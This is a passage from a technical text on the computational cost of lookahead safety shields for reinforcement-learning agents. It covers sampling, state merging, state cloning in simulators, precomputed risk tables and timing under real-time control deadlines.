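Here s₁ to s_C are the sampled next states. The risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe state on the last level. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper that builds on the algorithm, also assigns zero to the last level by default. In a shield, this means assuming that nothing bad happens beyond the horizon.

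The computing time for one decision is on the order of (nC)^H and does not depend on the number of states in the environment. The algorithm needs only an average, so it can ignore most of the possible outcomes. For the same reason, the sample an opinion poll needs for a given precision hardly depends on the size of the population.

The computation still grows exponentially with the horizon, and the proven guarantee requires an enormous number of samples. For example, with five actions, rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible total is 10. Guaranteeing a policy within 1 of the optimum then requires, by the paper's formula, a depth (H) of 79 and about 57 billion samples per action (C). The size of the resulting tree is a number with roughly 900 digits. Kearns and colleagues suggest increasing C and H gradually for as long as time allows, but the guarantee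 then no longer holds at the chosen accuracy.

They also propose taking fewer samples at deeper levels, which reduces the running time to its square root. They justify this by discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. That justification doesn't apply to a shield that gives equal weight to every accident within its horizon.

Small samples are a particular problem for safety because they often miss rare outcomes. With ten samples per action, the cart's shield can search to H = 2 in 26 milliseconds, but H = 3 takes 1.3 seconds. Ten samples also miss an outcome with a probability of 1 percent nine times out of ten. Catching it with 90 percent probability takes 230 samples, and searching to H = 2 would then take 13 seconds.

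The errors also tend to make the agent look safer than it is. Suppose each of the five actions leads to an accident with a probability of 10 percent. Ten samples of one action contain no accident 35 percent of the time. If each action is sampled ten times, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of the five shows no accident. Since the algorithm takes the lowest estimate, its estimate of the risk will usually be zero. In a deeper tree, it takes the lowest estimate in every state.

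### Listing states instead of paths

Different sequences of actions often lead to the same state, as they do on the cart's open grid, so a tree can contain the same state many times. If the shield lists each reachable state once and records where every action leads, it can compute the answer without following each path separately.

The computation is the backward search for dead ends, limited to the listed states and to H rounds. If the search has not added the current state by then, a safe path of H actions exists. If outcomes depend on chance, the shield computes the lowest possible risk for each state instead. Every round examines each combination of state, action and possible next state once, so the total cost is

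N · n · b · H,

where N is the number of states. The horizon appears only as a simple factor. If the growth is still exponential, the reason is that N grows exponentially with the horizon.

Laidlaw and colleagues listed the states that an agent could reach from the start of a game within a given number of decisions. Their data show how quickly N grows in practice.

| Game | Actions | Decisions | Action sequences | Distinct states |
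|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 3 | 10 | 59,049 | 198 |
| Freeway | 3 | 200 | 2.7 × 10^95 | 633,000 |
| Pong | 6 | 20 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 255 |
| Pong | 6 | 100 | 6.5 × 10^77 | 34.6 million |
| Hero | 18 | 10 | 3.6 × 10^12 | 4,890 |
| Bowling | 6 | 30 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 250,000 |
| Enduro | 9 | 10 | 3.5 × 10^9 | 25.4 million |

In Freeway, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 decisions roughly quadruples the number of states, so growth is closer to quadratic than exponential. In Pong, the number of states grows by about 23 percent per decision between 20 and 50 decisions, while the number of paths grows sixfold with each decision. Enduro, a racing game, has 25 million states after only 10 decisions, so listing them helps much less. A low count at a short horizon can also be misleading, as in Q*bert, which has 289 states after 10 decisions and 3.75 million after 20.

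For Pong, trying all six actions in each of 255 states takes 1,530 simulator steps, while a full tree of four levels takes 1,554. The shield could therefore look 20 decisions ahead instead of 4 for about the same number of steps. The real advantage is probably smaller. Laidlaw and colleagues merged states with the same screen, rewards and successors, so their program may have visited more states than the table shows. The counts also start from the beginning of the game, but a shield has to work from whatever state the agent is in.

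In Bowling, thirty decisions of 30 frames each cover 900 frames, roughly what the rule about hitting a pin requires. Searching a tree of that depth is infeasible, but at the speed measured for Pong, exploring six actions in each of 250,000 states would take 75 seconds on 64 cores. That is too slow for a single decision but practical as a one-off computation before the game.

The lower bound that Kearns and colleagues proved is consistent with these results, because no two paths in their example ever meet, which leaves no states to merge. They point out that if only N₀ states are reachable, a tree with merged states is at most N₀ wide and has a total size of at most about N₀ · H. The Snake shield also works on a list of states, but its computing time still rose exponentially with the horizon because a longer horizon made so many more positions reachable.

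In continuous spaces, two paths almost never reach exactly the same state. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) lets paths share states by drawing one set of C states for each future step and using it for all actions. To evaluate an action, the planner weights each of the next step's C states by how likely the action is to lead there. With n actions per state, this takes n · C² weightings per step of the horizon. One experiment used 512 states per step and 64 actions per state, which required 16.8 million weightings per step. Graphics processors can do these calculations in large batches, and a decision took between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds.

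For a fixed accuracy, the number of simulator calls provably grows at most with about the fifth power of the horizon, and the number of weightings with about the ninth. Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the bound on simulator calls by about 32 and the bound on weightings by about 512. In a full tree, it squares the number of paths.

The proof requires the shared states to cover wherever each action may lead. In a deterministic environment, an action leads to a single state, which the shared set almost certainly doesn't include. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman therefore spread each outcome over a small region of nearby states. Their bound on the resulting error assumes that value changes gradually between neighbouring states. That is reasonable for many rewards, but at the edge of a dead end, a tiny difference in position can separate a safe state from a certain accident.

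## Cutting the search with saved states, search order and merging

Most decisions don't need a full tree, which takes the cart's shield 24 seconds at H = 9. Giacobbe and colleagues, in the extended abstract of their Atari paper, compare their shield to a rudimentary chess computer that considers every combination of moves up to some bound, but the algorithm in the full paper usually does much less work.

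### The Atari shield step by step

At each decision, the shield of Giacobbe and colleagues works as follows:

1. Save the emulator's current state.
2. Simulate H steps in which the agent's own policy chooses every action.
3. If no state on this path is unsafe, carry out the agent's action.
4. Otherwise, go back to a saved state and try other actions, until a path of H safe steps turns up or no paths are left.
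5. Carry out the action the agent ranks highest among those that begin a safe path.
6. If no action begins a safe path, carry out the agent's original choice.

The ranking takes no extra computation, because the last layer of each agent's neural network already scores every action. But under step 5, the shield can't accept the agent's second choice until it has ruled out every continuation of the first. For the cart at H = 9, ruling out one action can take 488,281 simulated steps, or 4.9 seconds, however good the second choice is.

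After the first action, the shield can search in any order, since any safe continuation will do. For the cart, it makes sense to try waiting first, and for a car, braking. A good order shortens the search only if a safe path exists.

### One new step per decision

Suppose the game and the agent are both deterministic. At the first decision, the shield simulates states s₁ to s₉ and finds them all safe. The agent acts, and the game reaches s₁, as simulated. From there the agent will make the same choices as in the simulation, so the shield only has to simulate one more step, from s₉ to s₁₀. Over 1,000 decisions, it simulates 1,008 steps instead of 9,000. The number of times the agent's network has to run falls by the same proportion.

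While the agent follows the simulated path, the shield always finds a danger first at the far end. If s₁₀ is unsafe, the shield still has a path from s₁ that is safe for eight steps. It can go back to s₉ and try the other actions there, then do the same at s₈, and so on. In the best case, it finds a safe path after one extra step.

Atari games suit this method because they are deterministic once started. Giacobbe and colleagues varied only the start of each run, by letting the game continue for up to 30 frames without input.

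Many current experiments also add randomness later in the game. By default, the Atari software has a 25 percent chance on each frame of ignoring the agent's choice and repeating the last executed action, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. Researchers use these "sticky actions" so that an agent can't succeed by replaying a memorised sequence. The current versions of the games, described in the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, also hold each action for four frames.

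A sticky frame changes nothing if the agent repeats its previous action. If the agent switches to a new action, that action takes effect at once 75 percent of the time, one frame late 19 percent of the time, and two or three frames late 6 percent of the time. In the other 0.4 percent of cases, it has no effect during that decision. The shield can therefore rely on its simulated next state only three times out of four. When the game differs from the simulation, the shield has to discard the path and simulate nine new steps, which raises the average from one step per decision to three.

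That still takes little computing time, but finding one safe path is now much weaker evidence of safety. If the agent switches actions at all nine decisions, the run matches the simulation only 7.5 percent of the time. To cover every possible delay, the shield would have to follow up to 5⁹ paths, or almost two million, for a single sequence of actions.

Some older versions of the games hold each action for a random number of frames instead. The range is three to five frames according to Giacobbe and colleagues, and two to four according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. Either way, each action has three possible outcomes, so a sequence of nine actions has 19,683 possible paths.

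### What a saved state has to contain

To go back and try another action, the shield must save a copy of the simulator's full state and restore it later, which is called state cloning. *Rollback* (2026), a method for improving policies with a learned model, uses the same idea. It stores decision points along a recorded run and branches from them, so it doesn't have to generate the shared beginning again. A physical system can't be rewound, so its shield needs a simulator or a learned model. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), Goodall and Belardinelli use a learned model even for Atari, so that their shield doesn't need access to the emulator.

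An Atari game's full state includes its 128 bytes of memory and a set of registers and timers. A picture of the screen doesn't capture the full state. Many games draw some objects only on every other frame, so an enemy may be missing from the picture but still present in the game.

If the simulator uses random numbers, the engineer has to decide whether to copy the state of the random-number generator too. The comments in the Atari emulator's code, which docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2* reproduces, describe one function that copies the generator, `cloneSystemState`, and one that leaves it out, `cloneState`. According to these comments, only `cloneState` is suitable for planning.

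The comments don't give a reason, but the likely one is that a copied generator would let the shield predict exactly which frames are about to stick and time its moves around them. No controller could do this outside the simulator, so the shield would look safer in tests than it is.

If the saved state leaves out the random number generator, and the shield looks ahead in the same emulator that runs the game, the lookahead uses up random numbers and restoring the state doesn't reset the generator. The game then continues differently from an unshielded game with the same seed, even if the shield never intervenes. Using the same seeds to compare two horizons therefore doesn't fully control for chance.

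Engineers should also check that such settings work. The planning library plangym has a `clone_seeds` option for copying the generator, but the source code shows that the newer Atari class accepts this option and ignores it when saving and restoring. Only the class for an older emulator package uses it.

The programs around the simulator have states of their own, which a copy of the emulator may not include:

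- A time limit needs a count of the steps so far.
- With sticky actions, the next state depends on the action executed last. The Farama Foundation's source code for PettingZoo, a library for tasks with several agents, also gives its sticky-action program a separate random-number generator.
- An agent that bases its choices on the last few screens needs those screens back.
- The safety rule may keep a running total. In Boxing, one of Giacobbe and colleagues' rules labels a state unsafe once the opponent has landed 100 hits. If the shield doesn't reset this count between branches, hits from different simulated futures add up, and the shield reports a knockout that would never happen.

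In physics simulators, errors from restoring a saved state can be harder to notice. MuJoCo, which many robotics researchers use, computes contact forces by repeated approximation and can start each calculation from the accelerations of the previous step. According to the *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's manual, a copy of the state without these starting values gives almost the same physics. But in many systems tiny differences grow exponentially, so the restored run soon departs from the original. For a shield, this matters most at long horizons and near the edge of a dead end.

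MuJoCo defines an "integration state" that contains everything the next step depends on, including positions, velocities, the clock and any forces the user applies. Two copies of a simulation with the same integration state produce identical results.

Genesis World, another physics simulator, offers both a light snapshot and a full checkpoint. A checkpoint includes contacts and the solver's stored values, and a run resumed from it matches the original bit for bit. The snapshot holds only quantities such as positions and velocities, and Genesis World's *Checkpoints and simulation state* describes several behaviours that could trip up a shield:

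- Restoring a snapshot sets the clock to zero, so a hazard that depends on the time would appear at the wrong moment.
- It also makes the snapshot the scene's new starting state, so the next ordinary reset could begin an episode in the middle of an earlier lookahead.
- The software doesn't check whether the snapshot fits the scene. If it doesn't, restoring it either fails or silently corrupts the state.

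The tutorial *Restoring the MuJoCo State*, by ubi-coro, suggests testing the restore function by saving the state, taking five steps, restoring the state and comparing the restored numbers with the saved ones. This shows that the function works, but it can't reveal a quantity missing from the copy, because it compares only what was saved. A better test is to restore the state twice, repeat the same actions each time, and check that both runs agree to the end of the longest horizon the shield will use. In a simulator with random outcomes, both runs also need the same random numbers.

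### What copying costs

There are few published timings for saving and restoring states. In a 2019 code comment, the programmer christopherhesse reports that saving and restoring a game emulator at every step made the program 10 to 50 percent slower on most consoles, but 60 times slower on the Atari 2600. The programmer could not find the reason for the Atari slowdown. The comment concerns a different software package from the one Giacobbe and colleagues used, so the figures may not apply to their shield. They still show that an engineer should measure how long copying takes rather than assume it is fast.

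Copying more data than necessary also takes time. MuJoCo reserves enough memory to hold its intermediate results in the worst case. According to its manual, copying all of this memory is much slower than copying only the state, and it is often faster to copy the state and recompute the rest.

If copying a state is slow enough, the shield may run faster by saving only the current state and replaying each path from there. For the cart at H = 5, replaying takes 15,625 simulated steps instead of 3,905. Both methods need 3,124 restores, but replaying avoids 780 saves, so it is faster if one save takes longer than about 15 simulated steps. If the sixtyfold slowdown applied and saving accounted for half of it, one save would take as long as about 30 steps, and replaying would be faster.

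### Reusing earlier results

Giacobbe and colleagues' shield also stores the unsafe paths it finds and reuses them in later decisions. They report that this keeps the shield fast even when it finds violations, as long as H is small.

A shield can reuse results about danger more widely than results about safety. If it finds that every path from a state leads to harm within k actions, this stays true in a deterministic environment, so the shield can reuse the result at any later decision or in a later run. The result also holds for every horizon longer than k.

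A finding that a state has a safe path of H actions also stays true, but once the agent has taken the first action, the path covers only H − 1 more. The shield then has to extend it by one step, and sometimes it can't. For example, at the mouth of the lane, the cart's shield with H = 8 finds a path of eight safe actions. After the cart has driven in, seven of them are left, and the shield can't add an eighth.

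A safe path stays safe at every horizon if it reaches the end of the task or loops back to an earlier state. On the open grid, waiting leaves the cart in the same state, so one simulated step proves a cell safe for every horizon. If the state includes a clock, though, no state recurs, so a path cannot loop.

Stored dead ends can also make up for a horizon that is too short. The cart's shield with H = 8 detects that the lane is a dead end only once the cart is inside, but if it stores the result, it can block the entry in the next run. In simulated training, this may extend the effective lookahead with little extra computing time. However, it requires at least one accident and helps only if the agent reaches exactly the same state again.

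If outcomes depend on chance, the shield stores the lowest possible risk from a state. This risk can't fall as the horizon grows, so the value computed for five steps is a lower bound for nine. If that value is already above the threshold, the shield can reject the state without further simulation. Otherwise, it has to look at the remaining steps.

### Merging equal states

A tree search can merge equal states as it goes. Moving left and then up takes the cart to the same cell as moving up and then left, so the shield needs to search from that cell only once.

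The shield should store each result under both the state and the number of actions left to simulate. Suppose it first reaches a state with one action left, finds a safe one, and marks the state as safe. Another path then reaches the same state with eight actions left. The mark guarantees only one safe action, so relying on it could let the agent enter a dead end.

Model checkers, programs that search a system's states for errors, can have the same problem. According to the release notes for the model checker Spin, a depth-limited search can reach a state by a long path first, then skip it when a shorter path leads there. The search can then miss states that only the shorter path leaves enough steps to reach. An optional setting prevents this by making Spin store the depth of each visit.

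Breadth-first search avoids the problem because it finishes each level before starting the next, so it always reaches a state by a shortest path first. Model checkers can't use it on large systems because it needs too much memory, according to *Depth Bounded Explicit State Model Checking* (Udupa, Desai and Rajamani, 2011), which gives depth-first algorithms that still find every violation within k steps. Memory may be less of a problem for a shield, which searches only a small neighbourhood. But a depth-first search can stop after H steps if its first path is safe, while a breadth-first search has to work through all the earlier levels before it reaches depth H.

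For the cart, the saving is easy to calculate. After k actions, it can be in any cell up to k moves away. On an open grid, there are 2k² + 2k + 1 such cells, which form a diamond. The shield has to try all five actions from every cell on levels 0 to H − 1, so the number of states it expands is at most

1 + 5 + 13 + … + (2(H − 1)² + 2(H − 1) + 1) = H(2H² + 1)/3.

For H = 9, merging leaves 489 states and 2,445 simulated steps, which take 24 milliseconds instead of 24 seconds. The longest horizon that fits into 100 milliseconds is 14, with 9,170 steps. The cart needs a horizon of only 9 to stay out of the lane, so merging alone makes the search fast enough.

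The number of states now grows with the cube of the horizon, so faster hardware extends the horizon more than it does with a full tree. A simulator twice as fast would allow a horizon of 18.

The shield can save even more by listing each reachable state once, as described in the previous section. In the count above, it simulates many cells repeatedly. For example, it tries all five actions from the starting cell at every level, because the cart may have waited there. With a list, it simulates each of the 145 cells within eight moves only once, which takes 725 steps at H = 9, and looks up the results after that. If look-ups took no time, a horizon of 32 would fit into 100 milliseconds.

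Merging saves less work when the state records more about the past. Suppose the cart has a battery that loses one unit with every move but none while it waits. Two paths to the same cell may now leave different charges, which the shield has to treat as different states. At H = 9, the number of states to expand rises from 489 to 825, and the longest horizon that fits drops from 14 to 11.

A clock in the state is less of a problem, because all paths with the same number of actions show the same time and the shield can still merge them. But the shield can no longer recognise loops or reuse results from an earlier time.

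If a state contains the whole history, no two paths ever merge. Giacobbe and colleagues define their states this way in theory, as the full sequence of screens and actions so far. A shield that merges states should instead compare the emulator's memory and any counts the safety rule keeps.

Merging also gains little in continuous spaces and in games like Enduro, where the number of distinct states grows quickly. Storing and comparing states takes time, so merging may not be worthwhile if few paths lead to the same state.

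### Shortcuts that change the answer

The search can merge full states, abandon a path once it becomes unsafe, and stop at the first safe path without changing which actions the shield allows. When outcomes depend on chance, the shield can reject an action as soon as the outcomes it has examined push the risk above the threshold.

Skipping a known dead end is equally harmless. If the dead end is deeper than the remaining horizon, the shield may block an action that the bounded rule would allow, but that action would lead to an accident.

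The shield can also leave out duplicate actions and actions that have no effect. According to the Farama Foundation's *C++ Interface*, the Atari emulator can supply a reduced set of actions for each game.

Other shortcuts can produce wrong answers:

| Shortcut | Can it block a safe action? | Can it pass a dangerous one? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of the agent's later actions | Yes | No |
| Holding each later action for several frames | Yes | Only if the shield doesn't check every frame |
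| Leaving out some of an opponent's moves | No | Yes |
| Ignoring unlikely outcomes | No | Yes |
| Counting unlikely outcomes as accidents | Yes | No |
| Merging states that only look the same | Yes | Yes |

If the shield leaves some of the agent's later actions out of its search, it may miss the only safe path, but any safe path it finds is one the agent can take. The same is true if the shield holds each action for several frames, since an agent that chooses on every frame can hold an action too. So the shield can try the smaller search first and accept any safe path it finds. If it finds none, it has to repeat the search with all the actions before it blocks anything.

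Without this second search, a false alarm can lead to an accident. If braking is the only way to avoid a crash and the shield has left it out, no action passes the check. Under the Atari rule, the agent then keeps its original choice, which may be to accelerate.

Leaving out actions at the current decision carries a similar risk. *SafeBranch* (2026) tests a one-step lookahead for simulated household robots. At each decision, the agent proposes two actions, the program simulates both from the same saved state, and a language model scores the results for safety. The limit of two saves time, because the time per task grows roughly in proportion to the number of proposed actions. The program always carries out the higher-scoring action, so if both are dangerous, the robot does something dangerous even if a third action was safe.

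Ignoring unlikely outcomes can leave out a large share of the risk over many decisions, even if it looks reasonable for a single one. With sticky actions, a shield could ignore delays of two frames or more, which occur 6.25 percent of the time when the agent switches actions. Over nine switches, the chance of at least one such delay is 44 percent. The shield can avoid underestimating the risk by counting every ignored outcome as an accident, but then the calculated risk of a plan with nine switches is at least 44 percent. With a threshold of 5 percent, the shield would reject that plan even if the delays were harmless.

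Stopping the search after a fixed amount of computation is different because it may produce no answer. *Rollback* concentrates its simulations on the most promising branches and stops when it reaches a set limit. A shield could use such a search to find a safe path quickly, but if the search reaches the limit first, the shield won't know whether a safe path exists.

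## Fitting the computation into the time available

A moving machine's controller reads the sensors and sends a new command at fixed intervals, and the shield has to finish its check before the next command is due. This interval, called the control period, is 100 milliseconds for the cart. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, tested a safety check on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a control period of 50 milliseconds. They gave the check 25 milliseconds, leaving the other half of the period for tasks such as reading the sensors and computing the command.

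Training in a simulator usually has no such deadline, because the simulation can pause while the shield computes. Only the average computing time per decision then matters. If the shield takes one second for each of a million decisions, training takes about eleven and a half days longer, while a few decisions that take a minute each add only minutes.

On a real machine, the slowest checks matter because, at 20 decisions per second, a check that finishes on time in 99 percent of cases is late about once every five seconds.

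A safety check can finish on time and still be out of date. A car at 20 metres per second travels a metre in 50 milliseconds, so if the check starts from the last measured position and takes the whole control period, its result applies to a position the car has already left. The shield should start from the state it predicts for the moment when the command takes effect. If it can predict further ahead, it can start the check earlier and have more time to compute.

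### Using the time between decisions

Könighofer and colleagues gain time this way in their two-player Snake game. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before the opponent does. A learning agent controls one snake, and an agent trained beforehand controls the other. The shield has to keep the first snake's head from hitting the opponent or its own body. The snakes choose a direction only at corners and crossings, so the shield has the length of a corridor to prepare for the next decision:

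1. When the snake enters a corridor, the shield works out where the opponent could be by the time the snake reaches the next crossing, and how likely each position is. This requires a model of the opponent's behaviour.
2. From each of these positions, the shield adds every move the two snakes could make in the following h steps. The result is a small MDP that covers only the near future.
3. For each corridor leading out of the crossing, the model checker Storm computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the horizon. It weights the opponent's possible positions by their probabilities.
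4. At the crossing, the shield allows only the corridors with the lowest risk.

Since h counts from the next crossing, the model covers more than h steps. If the snake has just entered a corridor of eight cells and h is 15, the model covers 23 steps.

The opponent may commit to a direction while the snake is still in the corridor. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to turn left or right, and one of the snake's options is fatal only if the opponent turns right. The shield first gives this option a risk of 50 percent. After the turn, the true risk is either 0 or 100 percent, so the shield computes the risks again if it has time before the crossing. This update is quick because only the model's starting state changes, so the shield can reuse values from the first computation. An option with a risk of zero needs no update, because it is safe whatever the opponent does.

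The researchers timed 200 computations for each setting, with horizons from 10 to 29 and snakes of length 10 and 15. The times include building the MDP and computing the risks.

| Horizon | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| 20 | under 1 second | about 3 seconds |
| Near 30 | over 10 seconds | minutes |

The shield has as long to compute as the snake takes to travel the corridor. If the snake needs a quarter of a second per cell, a four-cell corridor gives the shield one second, which was always enough for a horizon of 17. A twelve-cell corridor gives it three seconds, which is only just enough for a horizon of 20. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that horizons near 30 would suit factory robots, whose tasks may each take minutes.

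*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) already reported these timings, from a 2.4 GHz laptop processor. A newer computer would be faster, but computing time grows exponentially with the horizon, which limits how much further the shield could look. If the longest time at a horizon of 17 was just under one second, it grew by about 44 percent per step between 17 and 20. At that rate, a computer ten times as fast would extend the horizon by about six steps.

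A computation can also take longer than the longest of the 200 measured times. If 1.5 percent of all computations took longer than a second, a random sample of 200 would still miss all of them about 5 percent of the time. The researchers recommend their method for settings where the average time between decisions is longer than the average computing time. That is a sensible minimum requirement, but a slow computation can still happen in a short corridor, where less time is available.

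The researchers' upper bound on the number of states predicts these times poorly. If each snake can reach three decisions, the bound is 11 times as high for snakes of length 15 as for snakes of length 10, yet the measured times differed only slightly. This is probably because the shield starts from the snakes' actual positions, so it has to cover only the turns they could still make.

The researchers advise setting h higher than the number of steps between any two neighbouring decision points. If a corridor is twelve cells long and h is 10, the check ends before the snake leaves it, so the shield can't determine whether there is a way out at the far end. A horizon of 13 covers that crossing, but it may still miss a trap that closes one corridor later. The rule therefore gives a lower limit on h, and the deepest dead end can require a much higher value.

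With h = 15, the shielded snake never lost a training game through a collision in the first learning experiment. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, while an agent trained and tested without a shield won 54. So 15 steps were enough on that map against that opponent. The researchers don't report the same experiment with a shorter horizon, so a check that takes less computing time might have worked as well.

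### Computing the risks in advance

The Pac-Man shield of Jansen and colleagues needs almost no time during the game because they computed the risks beforehand and stored them in a table. For the largest maze, this took five and a half hours (rounded to six in their paper) on a single processor core. The checks are independent, so four cores could finish in about an hour and a half.

Könighofer and colleagues compare these six hours with their own shield's times in Snake, but the six hours cover every decision in the maze, while each Snake time covers a single decision. The Pac-Man computation also handled one ghost at a time, which makes each check easier.

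Which approach takes less computing depends on how many decisions the agent will make. Suppose a Pac-Man decision offers three directions, and each direction needs a separate check for each of the four ghosts. The twelve checks take about 0.9 seconds. A shield that runs them during the game would use as much computing time in about 22,000 decisions as it takes to compute the whole table. A training run can easily include that many decisions, but a delivery robot that makes 300 a day would need more than two months to reach that number.

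The table takes much longer to compute when the horizon is longer. Near a horizon of 30, the Snake shield takes more than 10 seconds per decision, so a table for 10,000 decision states would take over 27 hours.

Jansen and colleagues also reduced the work by leaving out decisions that rarely matter. In a simulated warehouse, several fork-lifts carry packages to the same exit, and most of the danger arises at the crossings near it. Without a shield, the agent completed 16 percent of its training runs. Shielding the two crossings closest to the exit raised this to 31 percent, and shielding eight raised it to 71 percent. Shielding more had little further effect. An engineer could apply the same idea to a shield that computes as it runs, by using long searches only where dead ends occur.

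The shield can also reduce computing time, without changing the result, by ignoring any opponent too far away to reach the agent within the horizon.

Queries are fast once a table exists. Heck and colleagues measured about 700 to 3,000 queries per second in 2026, or 0.3 to 1.4 milliseconds each. These figures include the time to simulate the environment and start the program, but not the time to compute the lowest achievable risk for every state, which took less than a second for each of their models.

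The size of the model makes little difference to the speed of a query. The classical shield, which allows only the safest actions, answered 2,700 queries per second in a model with 15 states and 2,200 in one with 87,000. The slowest shield, which updates its own rules as the agent runs, answered 700 per second. All these shields use the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state, so their horizon is unlimited. The figures show how fast a shield can be when the model is small enough to analyse completely, but not how much more computing time a longer lookahead would take. They are also averages, so an occasional answer could be slow.

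### Meeting deadlines on vehicles and robots

The check on the racing car uses real-time reachability. It computes a series of boxes rather than simulating separate paths. Together, the boxes contain every state the car could reach within a set time, given the model and its assumed errors. If a box touches an obstacle, the track boundary or a box computed for another car, the system switches to a backup controller.

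Musau and colleagues chose a one-second lookahead based on the car's stopping time at the speeds they tested. One second covers 20 control periods, and a full tree of that depth would be far too large to compute in 25 milliseconds. Their check avoids the tree by assuming that the car holds the proposed command for the whole second. It can therefore reject a command even if the car could still steer to safety half a second later, a possibility the bounded-safety rule would take into account.

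The program makes several passes. The first divides the one-second lookahead into ten intervals, and each later pass halves the intervals, which makes the boxes fit the car's possible movements more closely. Because halving the intervals doubles the number of boxes, the program estimates that the next pass will take twice as long as the last one, and it stops if there isn't enough time.

Musau and colleagues ran 30 one-minute tests for each setting. On the car's own computer, the check took 9 to 10 milliseconds on average and exceeded its 25-millisecond limit in at most 0.03 percent of cases. With a 10-millisecond limit, it ran over in 0.6 to 1.6 percent of cases. In simulation on a laptop, it took about 15 milliseconds on average and exceeded the 25-millisecond limit in 2.6 to 2.8 percent of cases. At 20 checks per second, that is about one overrun every two seconds, even though the average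 is well below the limit.

Most of these late answers were probably still in time for the next command. In the laptop tests, the longest check in a run took about 28 milliseconds on average, and the control period is 50 milliseconds. On the car's computer, at the higher of two speeds, the longest check averaged 32 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 18, so a few checks may have approached or exceeded the control period.

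The researchers give two reasons for the late answers. They used ordinary Linux, which can interrupt a check to run something else, whereas a real-time operating system runs urgent tasks first. They also preferred to fit in as many passes as possible, at the risk of occasionally finishing late. They report the longest time they observed because the true worst case is usually unknown without analysing the program itself.

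The checks ran faster on the real car than on the laptop, although the laptop had the stronger processor. The researchers attribute this to the real track, which was narrower, so the check found more commands unsafe. A pass ends as soon as one box touches an obstacle, but it has to examine every box before it can call a command safe. A lookahead shield, by contrast, takes longer to block a command than to allow it. Tests of a shield's speed should therefore include many situations that produce its slower answer, which for a lookahead shield are dead ends.

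In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do most of the computation in advance for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. They first compute the states from which a backup controller can bring the robot back without exceeding this limit, which takes about 100 minutes per controller setting. While the robot drives, the program only predicts where the proposed command will take it, up to 15 control periods ahead, and checks whether the backup controller could recover from there.

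Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most. The longest check took almost 150 times as long as the average one, and the researchers say this gap needs further analysis. Still, even that check used less than a tenth of the 50-millisecond control period.

The five sets of timings cover different parts of the work:

| Study | Lookahead | Time | What the time covers | Processor |
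|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | 10 steps | 19,941 s in total | All risks for the largest maze, but no look-ups | One core of an Intel Core i7-4790K |
| Könighofer and colleagues | 17 steps after the next crossing | Under 1 s per decision | Building the MDP and computing the risks | Intel Core i7-4700MQ |
| Heck and colleagues | Unlimited | 0.3 to 1.4 ms per query | Queries, simulation and start-up, but not the advance computation of risks | One core of an AMD EPYC 9124 |
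| Musau and colleagues | 1 second, or 20 control periods | 9 to 10 ms per check | Building the boxes and testing for collisions | Nvidia Jetson TX2 |
| Jäger and colleagues | Up to 15 control periods | 0.028 ms per decision, at most 4.13 ms | Prediction and look-up, but not the 100 minutes of preparation | Intel Core i7-12700TE |

The two fastest methods rely on results from an earlier computation, and the racing car's check follows only one command. None of the three shows that a shield could search a large tree of actions within a few milliseconds.

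### Deepening the search step by step

A shield that searches the tree can make sure it has an answer at the deadline by increasing the horizon gradually. It searches to H = 1, starts again with H = 2, and continues until time runs out, then uses the result of the deepest search it has finished.

For the cart, the searches up to H = 5 take 5, 30, 155, 780 and 3,905 steps, or 4,875 in total. Going straight to H = 5 would take 3,905 steps, so the repetition adds 25 percent, or about 10 milliseconds. With 18 actions per state, it would add only 6 percent, because the last search would make up almost all of the work. With two actions, it would nearly double the total.

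In return, nobody has to know in advance how long the search will take. If one of the cart's five actions leads to a crash in every state, the tree is smaller, and the same procedure finishes H = 6 after 91 milliseconds. A shield with a fixed horizon of 5 would not use the remaining time to look a sixth step ahead.

Later searches can also skip any action that an earlier search has ruled out, which saves the shield some repeated work.

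After finishing H = 5, the cart's shield has 51 milliseconds left. A complete search to H = 6 would take 195 milliseconds, so starting one would be pointless. But searching to H = 6 for only the action the agent proposes takes 39 milliseconds, so the shield can finish that and respond after 88 milliseconds.

Restarting the search for each horizon adds proportionally more steps if the shield merges equal states, because the searches then grow more slowly and the earlier ones make up a larger share of the total. For the cart on the open grid, a merged search to H = 9 takes 2,445 steps, but all the searches from H = 1 to H = 9 take 6,825. The next search would push the total past the limit of 10,000 steps, so restarting reduces the longest horizon from 14 to 9. The shield can avoid restarting by keeping the last level in memory and continuing from there, as a breadth-first search does.

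Stopping early has different effects in the two methods that work in passes. Every pass of the racing car's check covers the full second, but the early passes use boxes that are too large. If the program stops after one of them, it may reject a safe command, but within its model it won't accept a dangerous one. An early search in the lookahead tree covers fewer steps, so it may allow an action that leads into a dead end. For example, if the deepest finished search has H = 5, the shield lets the cart into the lane.

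The shield should record which horizon it reached at every decision. If the engineer knows that the task requires H = 9, and a search with H = 5 finishes and allows an action, that should count as a missed deadline. If the search blocks the action, the result is final because a deeper search would not change it.

### When the time runs out

An unfinished search proves neither that an action is safe nor that it is dangerous. Suppose the cart stands in front of one of two lanes, which are identical except that the second has a side exit just before the wall. The shield has a horizon of 9 and happens to try the exit last. Searching every continuation after driving in can take 488,281 steps, but the shield only has time for 10,000. When time runs out, every path it has completed ends in a crash in either lane, so it cannot tell the first lane, which is a dead end, from the second, which is not.

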